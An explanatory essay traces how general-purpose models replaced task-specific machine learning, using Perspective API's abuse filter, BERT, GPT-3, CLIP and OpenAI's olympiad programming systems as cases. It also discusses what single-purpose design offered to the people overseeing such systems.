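# Why general-purpose AI models replaced task-specific machine learning, and what this means for safety and oversight

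## Task-specific and general-purpose models

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training adjusts the model's weights, a large set of numbers, until its outputs match what the builders want. Builders train and test a *task-specific model* for a single defined job, such as grading photographs of the eye for signs of disease. A *general-purpose model* can do many jobs with the same weights, including jobs its makers did not choose. Around 2011, people who wanted a machine-learning system generally built a task-specific one, with its own data, design and tests. In 2026, most new applications start from one of a few general-purpose models, which another organisation trained before anyone had decided what the application would do.

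Filtering abusive comments out of online discussions is a good example because, within about ten years, people have done it with task-specific models, general-purpose models, and approaches in between. Large websites receive more comments than moderators can read, so their operators want a program that picks out the ones likely to be abusive.

### Building a filter for one job

The builders first have to decide what counts as abuse. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) started from Wikipedia's policy against personal attacks and asked human annotators whether each comment contained a personal attack or harassment. They tested several wordings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement among annotators.

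The team then needed labels, but English Wikipedia had 63 million discussion comments from 2004 to 2015, far too many for people to label. Only about 1 percent of a random sample were attacks, which gives a model little to learn from, so the team added comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for attacking others. About 17 percent of those were attacks. The final set held 115,737 comments, each labeled by at least ten paid annotators who had scored at least 70 percent on a set of test questions.

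Wulczyn and colleagues represented each comment by its n-grams, which are short runs of words or characters. Runs of characters handle creative misspellings better, which helps because people often misspell insults. The researchers fed these features into either a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability, or a small neural network. In 2017, Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary where two of the three researchers worked, built a public filter using a convolutional neural network, which learns its own features from the text.

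Training needs a measure of error, or loss. For one comment, *Ex Machina* used the cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ yᵢ log ŷᵢ

Here yᵢ is the share of annotators who gave answer i, and ŷᵢ is the probability the model assigns to that answer. Suppose seven of ten annotators called a comment an attack. A model that gives "attack" a probability of 0.7 has a loss of about 0.61, the lowest possible for that comment, while a model that gives it 0.1 has a loss of about 1.64. Builders can also count only the majority verdict, which makes each yᵢ either 0 or 1. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the average loss over all the labelled comments.

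A model can do well on comments it has trained on by memorising them, so the team split the data 3:1:1 into a training set, a set for comparing designs, and a held-out test set. They also had to pick a threshold, the score above which a comment counts as an attack. A low threshold catches more attacks (higher recall) but flags more innocent comments (lower precision), and there is no formula for how many wrongly flagged comments are as bad as one missed attack.

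Jigsaw released its filter as Perspective API, a free service that gave each comment a website sent in a score between 0 and 1. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) puts its peak traffic at 500 million requests a day. A filter like this needs updating after launch because people invent new slurs and coded phrases, so incoming comments become less like those in the training set. Such a gap between training data and data in use is called *distribution shift*, and the usual remedy is to label new examples and retrain the model. Jigsaw retrained its model, but it did not publish a log of changes or let users stay on an older version.

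All this work went into a single task, defined in one particular way. A site that also wanted to catch spam, or abuse in Polish, generally had to start over.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

The next approach splits training into two stages. *Pretraining* is a long stage on broad, unlabelled data, in which the model usually learns to predict missing or upcoming pieces of that data. *Fine-tuning* continues training the same weights on a smaller set of examples of the specific task.

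*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Jigsaw and Google rebuilt Perspective this way. Half of the pretraining text came from a store of about 4.6 billion comments and messages, and half from web pages in many languages. The team blanked out 15 percent of the text, in stretches averaging 20 bytes (about 20 English letters), and trained a network to restore what was missing. They then replaced the part of the network that writes text with one that outputs a score, and fine-tuned the result on 38 million records that people had labelled for toxicity. Perspective had used separate models for separate languages until December 2021, when it began using this single model for ten new languages.

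Fine-tuning allowed Jigsaw to cover more languages. It is often promoted as a way to use fewer labels, but Jigsaw used 38 million labelled records, more than three hundred times the size of the *Ex Machina* set. Although most of these records were in English, the pretrained weights already captured a good deal about how other languages work, so the model had less to learn from the labels.

The language models behind today's chatbots pretrain on a plainer exercise, which is to predict the next word. (Strictly the unit is a *token*, a word or a piece of one.) Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021), in *Dive into Deep Learning*, a textbook, give the loss for a text of n words as

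loss = (1/n) Σ −log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The loss is the average, over all positions in the text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word, given all the words before it. Their example begins "It is raining". If the next word is "outside" and the model had given it a probability of 0.2, the loss at that position is about 1.6. If the model had favored "banana" and given "outside" a probability of only 0.0001, the loss would be about 9.2. Researchers often report the exponential of the average loss, called the *perplexity*. An average loss of 1.6 corresponds to a perplexity of about 5, as if the model were choosing among five equally likely words.

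Pretraining uses the same cross-entropy loss as the comment filter, but the label is the actual next word instead of the annotators' judgment. It needs no human labels because the correct outputs for any passage are the passage itself, shifted by one word. For the input "the time machine by", the correct outputs are "time machine by h", because the book's author is H. G. Wells. Every web page thus provides about as many labels as it has words. Predicting well across all those pages takes more than grammar. A model can more easily predict the next line of a quarrel if its weights capture how people insult each other, so it learns a good deal about abuse even though nobody chose abuse as a task.

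### Prompting a general-purpose model

A large enough language model makes it possible to skip fine-tuning too. In *prompting*, the user gives the model its task as text, without changing its weights. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works for moderation. The website's staff put their written policy into the prompt, add the comment, and ask whether the comment breaks the policy. They can include a few sample comments with the right answers. OpenAI has released a model for this use, gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes a developer's policy and returns a label with an explanation (Neumann and Turk, 2026, *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*).

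Prompting a general-purpose model appeals to platforms because they can apply a rule change quickly, by editing a paragraph of the prompt. If a platform uses a trained classifier, it has to write new guidelines and collect new labels, and relabelling the old data is often impractical.

Putting the policy in a prompt makes moderation less consistent. Annotators misread guidelines too, but their mistakes tend to average out over thousands of labelled comments, while nothing averages out the effects of a prompt's wording. Palla and colleagues warn that switching from paragraphs to bullet points, or changing the punctuation, can alter a model's decisions. *Case as Judge*, a moderation paper from November 2026, points out that a small rewording in a policy update can likewise change the verdict on an unchanged comment. Staff also still need some human labels to check that the model applies the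 policy as its writers meant it. Neumann and Turk argue that a policy in a prompt can never fully govern what the model does. That seems right, though labelled examples never fully governed a trained classifier either.

Prompting has changed the market for task-specific tools. Perspective API closes on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives "less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area" as one reason.

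### Emergence and homogenization

The best-known account of this change is *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021), a Stanford University report with more than a hundred contributors. The report introduced the term *foundation model* for any model that is trained on broad data, generally without human labels, and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Its examples were the language models BERT and GPT-3, and CLIP, which links images with text.

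They told the history through two ideas. *Emergence* means that behaviour comes out of training without anyone having constructed it. *Homogenization* means that more and more applications rest on the same methods. Both increased in three steps:

| Period | What came from training instead of design | What different applications shared |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, from the 1990s | How to do the task | The learning algorithm, such as logistic regression |
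| Deep learning, from about 2010 | The features as well | The network architecture |
| Foundation models, from the end of 2018 | Whole abilities | The trained model itself |

The comment filter went through all three stages, a little late. In 2016 people were still choosing n-grams by hand, the 2017 network learned its own features, and a prompted model can already follow a written policy. The Stanford group's main example of an emergent ability was GPT-3's capacity to take on a task from a description in its prompt, which its developers had neither specifically trained for nor expected. Developers have since trained for this deliberately, so "emergent" now describes the ability's origin better than its present state. Homogenization means that both improvements and flaws in a shared model reach everything built on it.

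*Computer Audition* (Triantafyllopoulos, Tsangko and colleagues, 2024) describes how research on recognising everyday sounds followed nearly the same path as research on language. For decades, audio researchers built custom solutions to ever narrower problems. They then converged on common architectures and, more recently, on single models that handle many tasks.

The Stanford group considered the name "general-purpose model" but rejected it because they thought it hid how unfinished such a model is until someone adapts it. The name has caught on anyway, and European law now defines it, but generality is a matter of degree. The *Ex Machina* classifier did only one task, yet its builders left out each user's history partly so that it would work on sites other than Wikipedia. The 2021 Perspective model covered many languages, and its makers could fine-tune it further to detect veiled insults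 or hateful emoji, but it could not summarise a contract. A chatbot's model can do that and moderate comments as well. It can do more tasks than the Perspective model, but no obvious line separates the two.

### What a single purpose gave overseers

Use-case engineering, the practice of building each model around one use, was slow and expensive, but it made the result easier to check. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record of what it is for and how well it works, and included one for Perspective's toxicity classifier. The card named Jigsaw as the developer and defined "toxic", as used in the labels, as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make someone leave the discussion. It listed helping human moderators and giving feedback to people writing comments as intended uses, and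 excluded fully automated moderation and judgments about particular individuals. The inputs were comments like those people post on forums. The test set consisted of template sentences with different identity terms swapped in, because of a known worry that the classifier might penalise a sentence merely for naming a group.

An overseer therefore had a named purpose, a bounded range of inputs, a matching test set and one builder to hold responsible. But Hartmann and colleagues collected 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and found that researchers had taken it well beyond its purpose. Sixty-one of the papers used it to grade the output of language models, 29 used it to filter their training data, and some used its toxicity score as a measure of hate speech or political incivility. The documentation also did not mention that the system scored only the first 501 characters of a text.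 The stated purpose did not prevent misuse, but it gave critics something definite to measure the misuse against.

A general-purpose model is much harder to test than a task-specific one. *Foundation models in brief* (2022) notes that the model has no single task, and so no single measure of success, and that testers often do not know how it will be applied. If they test it on a particular task anyway, a poor result may come from how they adapted the model rather than from the model itself. They can still run a *capability evaluation*, which tests what the model is able to do, but this does not establish whether a particular product does its job.

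### The model and the product around it

The two questions can have different answers because a model is only one component of the system people use. Bommasani and colleagues divide the process into data creation, data selection, training, adaptation and deployment, and point out that a different organisation may handle each stage. Adaptation can add search, fixed rules or extra filters, so a model that sometimes produces toxic text may still be part of a tolerable product. Bommasani and colleagues also found it easier to reason about the social effects of a specific system with specific users than about the effects of a model that could be used anywhere.

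Jigsaw was the *provider* of Perspective, the organisation that makes the model, and a newspaper that used it on its comment pages was a *deployer*. If a comment scored 0.8, one newspaper might hide it at once, another might send it to a moderator, and a third might ask the writer to reconsider before posting. All three would be using the same model, but a reader whose comment was affected would have a different complaint at each.

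A deployer that uses a prompted model to filter comments also writes the definition of abuse, in the prompt. When the filter removes a harmless comment, the cause may be the provider's weights or the deployer's wording. Palla and colleagues warn that changes to prompts are hard to track, so it may be difficult to establish afterwards which wording was in use.

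## Language and image recognition, 2011 to 2022

Language processing and image recognition were the first two fields in which a single pretrained model replaced many task-specific ones. Researchers in both fields compared their systems on *benchmarks*, shared test sets with published scores, so there is a good record of when general models took over and where they fell short.

### From word vectors to BERT

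In the early 2010s, a program that tagged nouns and verbs usually had little in common with one that picked out the names of people and companies. Researchers designed the features for each by hand. In 2011, Ronan Collobert and colleagues showed that one neural network design could do both jobs, mark phrases, and work out who did what to whom. They still needed labelled examples for every task, but the networks could start from the same word vectors, which the team had learned from unlabelled text.

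A *word vector* is a list of numbers that represents a word. Training sets the numbers so that words used in similar surroundings, such as "Tuesday" and "Thursday", end up with similar lists. A network whose labelled examples include "Tuesday" but not "Thursday" can then handle both. Word vectors became standard in the 2010s, but each word had only one vector, so "bank" had the same numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. ELMo, released in 2018, fixed this by running two pretrained language models over each sentence, one from left to right and one from right to left, and combining their outputs into a vector for each word that depended on the rest of the sentence.

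People who used ELMo still built a separate network for each task and fed ELMo's vectors into it. ULMFiT and OpenAI's first GPT model, also from 2018, made the separate network unnecessary. Researchers pretrained a whole language model and fine-tuned all of it for the task, so only a few weights had to be trained from scratch.

Later that year, *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) changed the pretraining exercise. GPT and BERT are both *transformers*, a network design from 2017 in which the representation of each word draws on other words in the text. GPT was trained to predict the next word, so each word could draw only on the words to its left. Otherwise the network would have been given the answer. To let each word draw on both sides, Devlin and colleagues at Google hid 15 percent of the tokens and trained the network to restore them, much as Jigsaw later did for Perspective. They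 also trained it to tell whether the second of two sentences had followed the first in the original text. The text came from books (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion).

To adapt BERT to a task, the team added a single layer of weights and fine-tuned the whole network on labelled examples. For a task with three possible answers, the new layer in the larger version of BERT had 3,072 weights, on top of about 340 million pretrained ones. Reproducing each result from the pretrained model took at most an hour on one of Google's machine-learning processors.

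BERT set records on eleven tasks. On GLUE, a collection of language tasks with one overall score, it reached 80.5, against 72.8 for GPT. Devlin and colleagues also listed the scores task by task, and four of them show how uneven the progress was:

| Task | Labelled examples | Best system before GPT | GPT | BERT (larger version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 392,000 | 80.6 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
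| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 67,000 | 93.2 | 91.3 | 94.9 |
| Is a sentence acceptable English? (CoLA) | 8,500 | 35.0 | 45.4 | 60.5 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 2,500 | 61.7 | 56.0 | 70.1 |

GPT scored below older systems on two of these four tasks, so in mid-2018 it was not yet obvious that pretraining a whole network was the better approach. BERT beat the older systems on all four. It gained most on the grammar task, which had few labels and a lot of room for improvement, but it also gained six points on a task with 392,000 labelled examples. BERT's larger size only partly explains its lead over GPT. A smaller version, built to match GPT's size, averaged 79.6 across the tasks, compared with GPT's 75.1.

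The tasks shared one pretrained model, but each still had its own labelled data and its own fine-tuned copy of the model. Someone using BERT for eleven tasks had to train, test and store eleven models.

### GPT-3 and tasks written as text

BERT was good at predicting missing words but poorly suited to writing text, so every task needed its own output layer. A left-to-right model such as GPT can write any answer in words. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, used this to avoid fine-tuning. They trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, about 500 times as many as the larger BERT. They then tested it on more than two dozen datasets without changing its weights. In a *zero-shot* test, the prompt contained only an instruction. A *one-shot* prompt added one worked example, and a *few-shot* prompt added as many as would fit, usually between 10 and 100.

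The OpenAI team wanted to spare users from labelling thousands of examples for every new task, and they also doubted that fine-tuned models were as good as their scores suggested. A large model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset can pick up accidental patterns in it. If most sentence pairs containing "not" happen to be contradictions, for example, a model can score well by looking for "not". Prompting makes this less likely because the model is shown few or no examples from the dataset. However, if a model was trained on much of the web, its training data may have included the test questions. Brown and colleagues searched for such overlaps and found little effect on most datasets. They marked or left out the results where they suspected a larger effect.

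GPT-3 did best on questions of fact. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it got 64.3 percent right with no examples, 68.0 percent with one and 71.2 percent with many. The last score was as good as that of any fine-tuned model that also had to answer without looking anything up.

Fine-tuned models still beat GPT-3 on many tasks. On CoQA, which tests conversational questions about a passage, GPT-3's best score was 85.0 on a measure that combines precision and recall, while the best fine-tuned system scored above 90. GPT-3 also scored poorly on ANLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and on the reading-comprehension sets RACE and QuAC. A team with one task and plenty of labelled data would usually still have done better by fine-tuning. But these results compare prompting a very large model with fine-tuning much smaller ones. Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3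 itself, so their results do not show how much of the gap was due to prompting.

OpenAI trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3, starting at 125 million weights, and found that the larger ones usually gained more from examples in the prompt. This gave the company reason to expect that prompting would keep working better as models grew.

### Why predicting text teaches other tasks

GPT-3 learned almost entirely by predicting the next token, with no separate training in translation or arithmetic. But web text contains many sentences that only someone with those skills could finish reliably. Predicting the next word of "The French for 'cheese' is" requires translation, "She had 17 eggs and sold 9, which left her with" requires subtraction, and "The capital of Kenya is" requires knowing a fact. After "The acting was wooden and the jokes fell flat, so overall I thought the film was", the likely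 next words depend on whether the review is positive, which is also what models must determine in the SST-2 benchmark.

The same idea helps explain why examples in a prompt work. A web page might list English words next to their French equivalents. A model can predict the fifth pair better if it uses the first four, so training rewards picking up a pattern partway through a text. A few-shot prompt looks much like such a page. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training data.

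This explanation is hard to test on a model the size of GPT-3, because its training data contains almost everything. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) tested it on tiny models trained on Lisp, a programming language with many nested brackets. Some models were trained on code with all the brackets removed, and others on code that kept them in part or all of it. The experiment measured how much lower each model's loss was on correct code than on the same code with its brackets shuffled. Without brackets in training, the difference was essentially zero (−0.002). It rose to 0.46 when a tenth of the code kept its brackets and to 0.78 when all of it did. Next-token prediction taught the models the structure without labels marking which code was correct, as long as the structure was in the data.

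### When a general model can match every specialist

Dalla Riva also proves a "generalist advantage" theorem, which gives conditions under which one model does at least as well as a specialist on every task. The proof starts by splitting the lowest loss a model can reach into two parts:

lowest loss = unavoidable uncertainty + excess loss

Some loss is unavoidable even for a perfect predictor, because a writer could often have chosen a different word. Excess loss arises when a model treats two situations as the same although different words follow in each. Suppose half the training texts are French and half are Italian, and at some point the next word is always "et" in French and always "e" in Italian. A model can reach a loss of zero there if it distinguishes the two languages. If it doesn't, it can at best give each word a probability of 0.5, and the resulting loss of about 0.69 is all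 excess.

If a general model has no excess loss on an equal mixture of texts from several tasks, then it has none on any of the tasks, and no specialist can beat it even on the specialist's own task. The mixture contains every task's texts, so any distinction that matters for one task also matters for the mixture. A specialist may fail to distinguish situations that its own task never required it to separate. If another task requires that distinction, the specialist has excess loss there, and the general model does better on any mixture that includes that task.

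The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the general model has no excess loss, which can fail in several ways. One is that the model may be too small. For example, if a model can distinguish 100 kinds of situation and two tasks each require 80, with no overlap, a specialist of that size could handle either task perfectly, but a general model of the same size would have to treat some different situations as the same. Dalla Riva proves that some excess loss is inevitable when no available model can make all the necessary distinctions. The generalist advantage theorem then no longer applies, and a specialist may perform better.

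Training a model on many tasks also gives each task less weight. In an equal mixture of a hundred tasks, a distinction that matters for only one of them affects the average loss a hundredth as much as that task's own loss. If training favours simpler representations even slightly, it is likely to drop these distinctions first. This is a reason to expect general models to be weakest on rare, specialised material, even when some of it was in their training data.

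A model can also learn every distinction it needs and still fail to use one when answering. Asking the model to write out its steps, a technique people discovered after GPT-3's release, can reduce this failure, but a prompt cannot supply a distinction that is missing from the weights.

The theorem also requires the weights to stay fixed across tasks, which rules out BERT, since each task had its own fine-tuned copy. GPT-3 met that condition, but it had no guarantee of zero excess loss, and fine-tuned models beat it on several tasks. Dalla Riva states that the results concern the best achievable predictor, not the one ordinary training will find. The theorem shows that a general model need not be worse at any one task, but it does not explain why the general models of 2018 to 2022 overtook specialists. The likelier reason is that they trained on far more text than any single task's labelled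 dataset contained.

### CLIP and image recognition

Researchers in image recognition were reusing networks well before BERT. They had ImageNet, which contained 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 categories. After a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, researchers routinely took a network trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it for another purpose. But people had to label all the pretraining images, and the network could only choose among categories that someone had listed in advance.

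CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from about 400 million images and the text that accompanied them online. It consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector and the other does the same for a caption. Training takes a batch of N image-caption pairs and makes each image's vector more similar to that of its own caption than to those of the others. For the images, the loss is

loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ]

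where sᵢⱼ is a scaled measure of the similarity between image i and caption j. The fraction in brackets is the probability the model gives to the right caption, so this is the cross-entropy again, with the caption in place of a label. A matching term does the same in the other direction, picking out the right image for each caption.

To sort photographs of birds with OpenAI's CLIP, a user writes one caption per category, such as "a photo of a heron" and "a photo of a stork", and CLIP picks the caption that best matches each image. Adding a category takes one more caption and no labelled photographs. Used this way, known as zero-shot, CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on. OpenAI tested CLIP on more than 30 datasets, for tasks including reading text in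 images, recognising actions in videos and working out where a photo was taken. It was often, though not always, competitive with a classifier trained for the dataset.

CLIP also lost less accuracy than most ImageNet classifiers under distribution shift. ImageNetV2 is a test set built by repeating the original ImageNet collection procedure as closely as possible. People do about equally well on both sets, but most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2. CLIP models lose about 6, according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*, reports that the model closes the "robustness gap" by up to 75 percent, but the reduction on ImageNetV2 is about 50 percent.

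A more accurate classifier usually does better on the shifted images too, so a fair comparison has to allow for accuracy. Researchers do this with *effective robustness*:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted set − accuracy expected from the ImageNet score

The expected accuracy comes from a curve fitted to many ordinary ImageNet classifiers. If classifiers that score 75 percent on ImageNet typically score 63 percent on ImageNetV2, and a CLIP model with the same ImageNet score scores 69 percent on ImageNetV2, its effective robustness is 6 percentage points. Before CLIP, years of work on new training methods had produced almost no gains on this measure.

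### Where CLIP's robustness came from

CLIP differed from ordinary classifiers in several ways, so it was unclear which one explained its gains. OpenAI attributed them to CLIP not having been trained on the benchmark used to test it. Many researchers suspected that language was the cause, since models trained on images and text together were the first to show large gains. Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes: the amount of training data, its variety, captions in training, written prompts in testing, and the loss function.

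To isolate the effect of captions, researchers needed images that had both captions and category labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they retrieved the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. They then trained one network on the images with captions, as CLIP was trained, and the same kind of network on the same images with category labels. Both networks followed roughly the same line as other ImageNet classifiers, so the captions had added no effective robustness.

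They also ran the reverse test, using 15 million captioned images from the web. They pretrained a network on the images alone, then turned the captions into labels by searching them for the names of ImageNet categories. Without a language model, the result was about as accurate as CLIP training on the same data. Earlier work had already ruled out the number of images as the explanation for CLIP's robustness, since training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. The remaining explanation was the variety of the images. In this account, captions helped only indirectly, by allowing OpenAI to use hundreds of millions of varied images that nobody would have sorted into categories.

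The experiment on captions is well designed, but its models were weak. The best model trained on captions scored 31.5 percent on ImageNet, far below CLIP, so language may contribute to robustness at higher accuracy. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still describes the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question, though it agrees that comparisons must control for the pretraining data.

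CLIP may also have done well on the shifted test sets because its training data already contained similar images, in which case the test sets were hardly a shift at all. Some of them consist of sketches and artistic renderings, which are common on the web. To test this explanation, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) removed the closest matches to the test images from a large web dataset until it was no more similar to the test sets than ImageNet was, then retrained CLIP on the rest. Accuracy fell on some of the test sets but stayed high overall, so similarity to the test images seems to explain part of CLIP's advantage but not most of it.

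A general model's robustness depends on what was in its training data, which users of CLIP cannot check because OpenAI did not release it. Fang and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that effective robustness declines almost steadily during fine-tuning, so a team that adapts CLIP to its own images may gain accuracy on those but lose some of the model's robustness to unfamiliar ones.

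General models did not take over every visual task. In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (2025), Ramachandran and colleagues tested general models on standard tasks such as outlining objects and estimating depth. None came close to the best specialist systems on any task, and the general models were weaker at judging shape and distance than at recognising what was in the picture. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

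### What happened to the researchers

Few of the 19 researchers interviewed for Quanta Magazine's 2025 oral history of language processing had seen the change coming. R. Thomas McCoy, now a linguist at Yale, recalled that his research team considered looking into transformers in 2017 and decided they were a fad. Julian Michael, then a doctoral student, said people abandoned many projects when BERT appeared in 2018. GPT-3 was a bigger shock for some. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried it on the dissertation topics of his recent students and concluded that he could reproduce five years of a student's work in about a month.

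OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and it gave everyone else the same shock. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said that the problems many researchers were working on disappeared in a day. At a leading conference the following week, people asked whether it would be the last. Hugging Face, a company known for sharing open models, dismissed part of its research team. A manager there advised an employee, Nazneen Rajani, to choose between pretraining models and teaching pretrained models to follow instructions.

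Some whole topics lost their importance. Christopher Potts of Stanford had spent years classifying sentences as positive or negative, once a central problem, and described it as peripheral now that the field concentrates on generating text. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) reports similar views from interviews with 26 researchers. One recalled that the field took about 20 years to master tagging nouns and verbs, whereas models now exhaust a new benchmark within a few years or even months. The same researcher said classification stopped being an open problem in 2020. When asked what "solved" meant, though, most interviewees made only the weaker claim that a benchmark can be solved, but rarely the problem behind it.

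These are the memories of small, hand-picked groups, and the second set of interviews happened to begin just as ChatGPT came out. Published papers suggest a similar pattern. *Paradigm Shift in Natural Language Processing* (2021) tracked papers on a range of language tasks from 2012 to 2021 and found that researchers switched between modelling approaches more often over time, especially after pretrained models arrived.

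GPT-3 changed who could set up a new task. Before it, that took a labelled dataset and someone who could train a model. Afterwards it took a few lines of instructions, at least for tasks where the results were good enough. Not everyone accepts that the move to general-purpose models was so fundamental. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen told Quanta Magazine that the principle has been the same since the word vectors of 2013: learn something from a large amount of text and hope it helps with something else. She is right about the principle, and each step from word vectors to BERT reused more of the pretrained network.

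The change also made the field more dependent on a few methods and companies. Some of the people Gururaja and colleagues interviewed complained of a "deep learning monoculture" in which everyone adopts one approach and abandons the rest. GPT-3 was available only as a paid service, which led to arguments over whether experiments on it counted as science. Rogers no longer saw the point of building another benchmark for it and called such work free product testing. McCoy thinks researchers studying what a model can do should choose one whose training data they can inspect, and says most do not.

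The dependence may not last. In *First Tragedy, then Parse*, Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues (2024) compare the period to 2005, when very large statistical models began to dominate machine translation, and argue that differences in scale between laboratories are temporary. They expect a shortage of suitable data to hold back many applications for longer than a shortage of hardware. As an example, Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India told Quanta that after ChatGPT appeared, developers in India first planned to let models work in English and translate the results. A maths problem about sharing a key lime pie could then be translated into correct Hindi, but most of its readers would not know what a key lime pie is.

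## Programming contests

The tests of GPT-3 could not show how much specialisation helps, but programming contests allow a clearer comparison. In 2024 OpenAI built a system for one contest, and later ran a newer model on that contest's six problems without most of the system's components.

The contest was the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), an annual competition for high-school students. Contestants get two five-hour sessions with three problems in each. They write programs that must give correct answers on hidden tests, within limits on time and memory. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks. In an easy subtask, the input might have at most 100 numbers, so a slow method is good enough, while the hardest might allow a million. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best score on each subtask. A computer marks every program, so a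 company can also train a model on old problems by trial and error without paying anyone to grade its attempts.

### OpenAI's system for the 2024 olympiad

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Wei et al., 2025) describes both of OpenAI's attempts. The first began with o1, a *reasoning model*, meaning a language model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI had trained o1 with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the kinds of working that led to correct answers more likely. The team then made a version for the olympiad, called o1-ioi, by continuing this training on hard programming problems, with an emphasis on the language C++ and the contest's submission format.

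The team then designed a procedure for deciding what to submit:

1. They split each problem into its subtasks, making one copy of the problem statement for each and deleting the information about the others.
2. They had o1-ioi write 10,000 programs for every subtask.
3. They had the model write more programs to generate random test inputs, and others to check whether an input obeyed the subtask's rules. They kept an input if at least 75 percent of the checkers accepted it.
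4. They ran all the candidate programs on these inputs and grouped those with identical outputs into clusters.
5. They scored each program with a learned scoring function, counting against it any errors on the generated inputs or failures on the contest's public examples. A cluster's score was the average for its programs, minus a penalty for each one already submitted.
6. They submitted up to 50 programs per problem, rotating through the subtasks from the hardest down and taking the top program from the top cluster each time. After solving a subtask they stopped submitting for it, and they threw out candidates for harder subtasks that disagreed with the solution.

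Clustering keeps the system from using all 50 submissions on programs that make the same mistake. If two programs give the same output on a couple of hundred varied inputs, they will probably get the same score, so the team can submit one to learn how both would probably do. The penalty in step 5 then moves the next submission to a different cluster. The team set the size of the penalties by simulating the whole process on earlier years' olympiad problems.

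In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600 points, placing it in the 49th percentile. Fifty submissions picked at random would have averaged 156, so the selection procedure added 57 points. When the team submitted all 10,000 programs per problem, which the rules forbid, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model had therefore written enough good programs for a gold medal, but the selection procedure closed only a little over a quarter of the gap between picking at random and submitting everything.

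The same team measured the effect of each part on simulated contests from Codeforces, a website that gives programmers ratings similar to those in chess. The original o1 had a rating of 1673. Extra training on code raised it to 1807, and rejecting any program that failed the public examples raised it to 2092. The rest of the selection procedure, clustering and reranking, raised it to 2214. The one-line filter therefore added 285 points, compared with 256 from the extra training, clustering and reranking combined.

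### Self-checking in o3

OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, was trained with much more reinforcement learning and did not use this procedure. The team gave it each olympiad problem whole, sampled 1,024 programs, and submitted the 50 on which the model had done the most computation. It scored 395.64, well above the threshold for a gold medal. On Codeforces, an earlier version of o3 reached a rating of 2724, about 500 points above the full o1-ioi system.

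Part of the explanation is that o3 had learned to check its own programs. Suppose the task is to find the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. A program that tries every stretch is easy to get right but far too slow for a list of a million numbers, so a contestant needs a faster program, which is easier to get wrong. El-Kishky and colleagues found that on problems like this, where correctness is hard to confirm, o3 often wrote both programs, ran them on small random inputs, and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, the fast program probably had a bug, and o3 could fix it before answering. In one published example, o3 tested strings of one to four letters this way.

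Nobody had programmed this check into o3. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour more common when it leads to correct answers, and checking makes a correct answer more likely, so it isn't surprising that o3 learned to check. The check served the same purpose as the generated tests in o1-ioi's procedure, but it came earlier, while the model could still repair the program. It was also less predictable, because o3 wrote a slow program "often" rather than every time, whereas an engineer could list the checks that every o1-ioi submission had gone through.

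The comparison has some limits. OpenAI tested o3 after the olympiad, using a version with more recent training data. That data ended before the contest, however, and a search found none of the contest problems in it. OpenAI changed the model and the selection procedure together, and did not report what o3 would have scored with o1-ioi's procedure or how much of o3's training consisted of programming problems. o3 still used a selection rule, though a very simple one.

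That rule probably contributed little to o3's gold medal. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), Samadi, Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA tested a similar rule with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. On the 2025 olympiad problems, submitting the programs with the longest reasoning scored 277, compared with 300 for picking programs at random. The rule may work better with o3.

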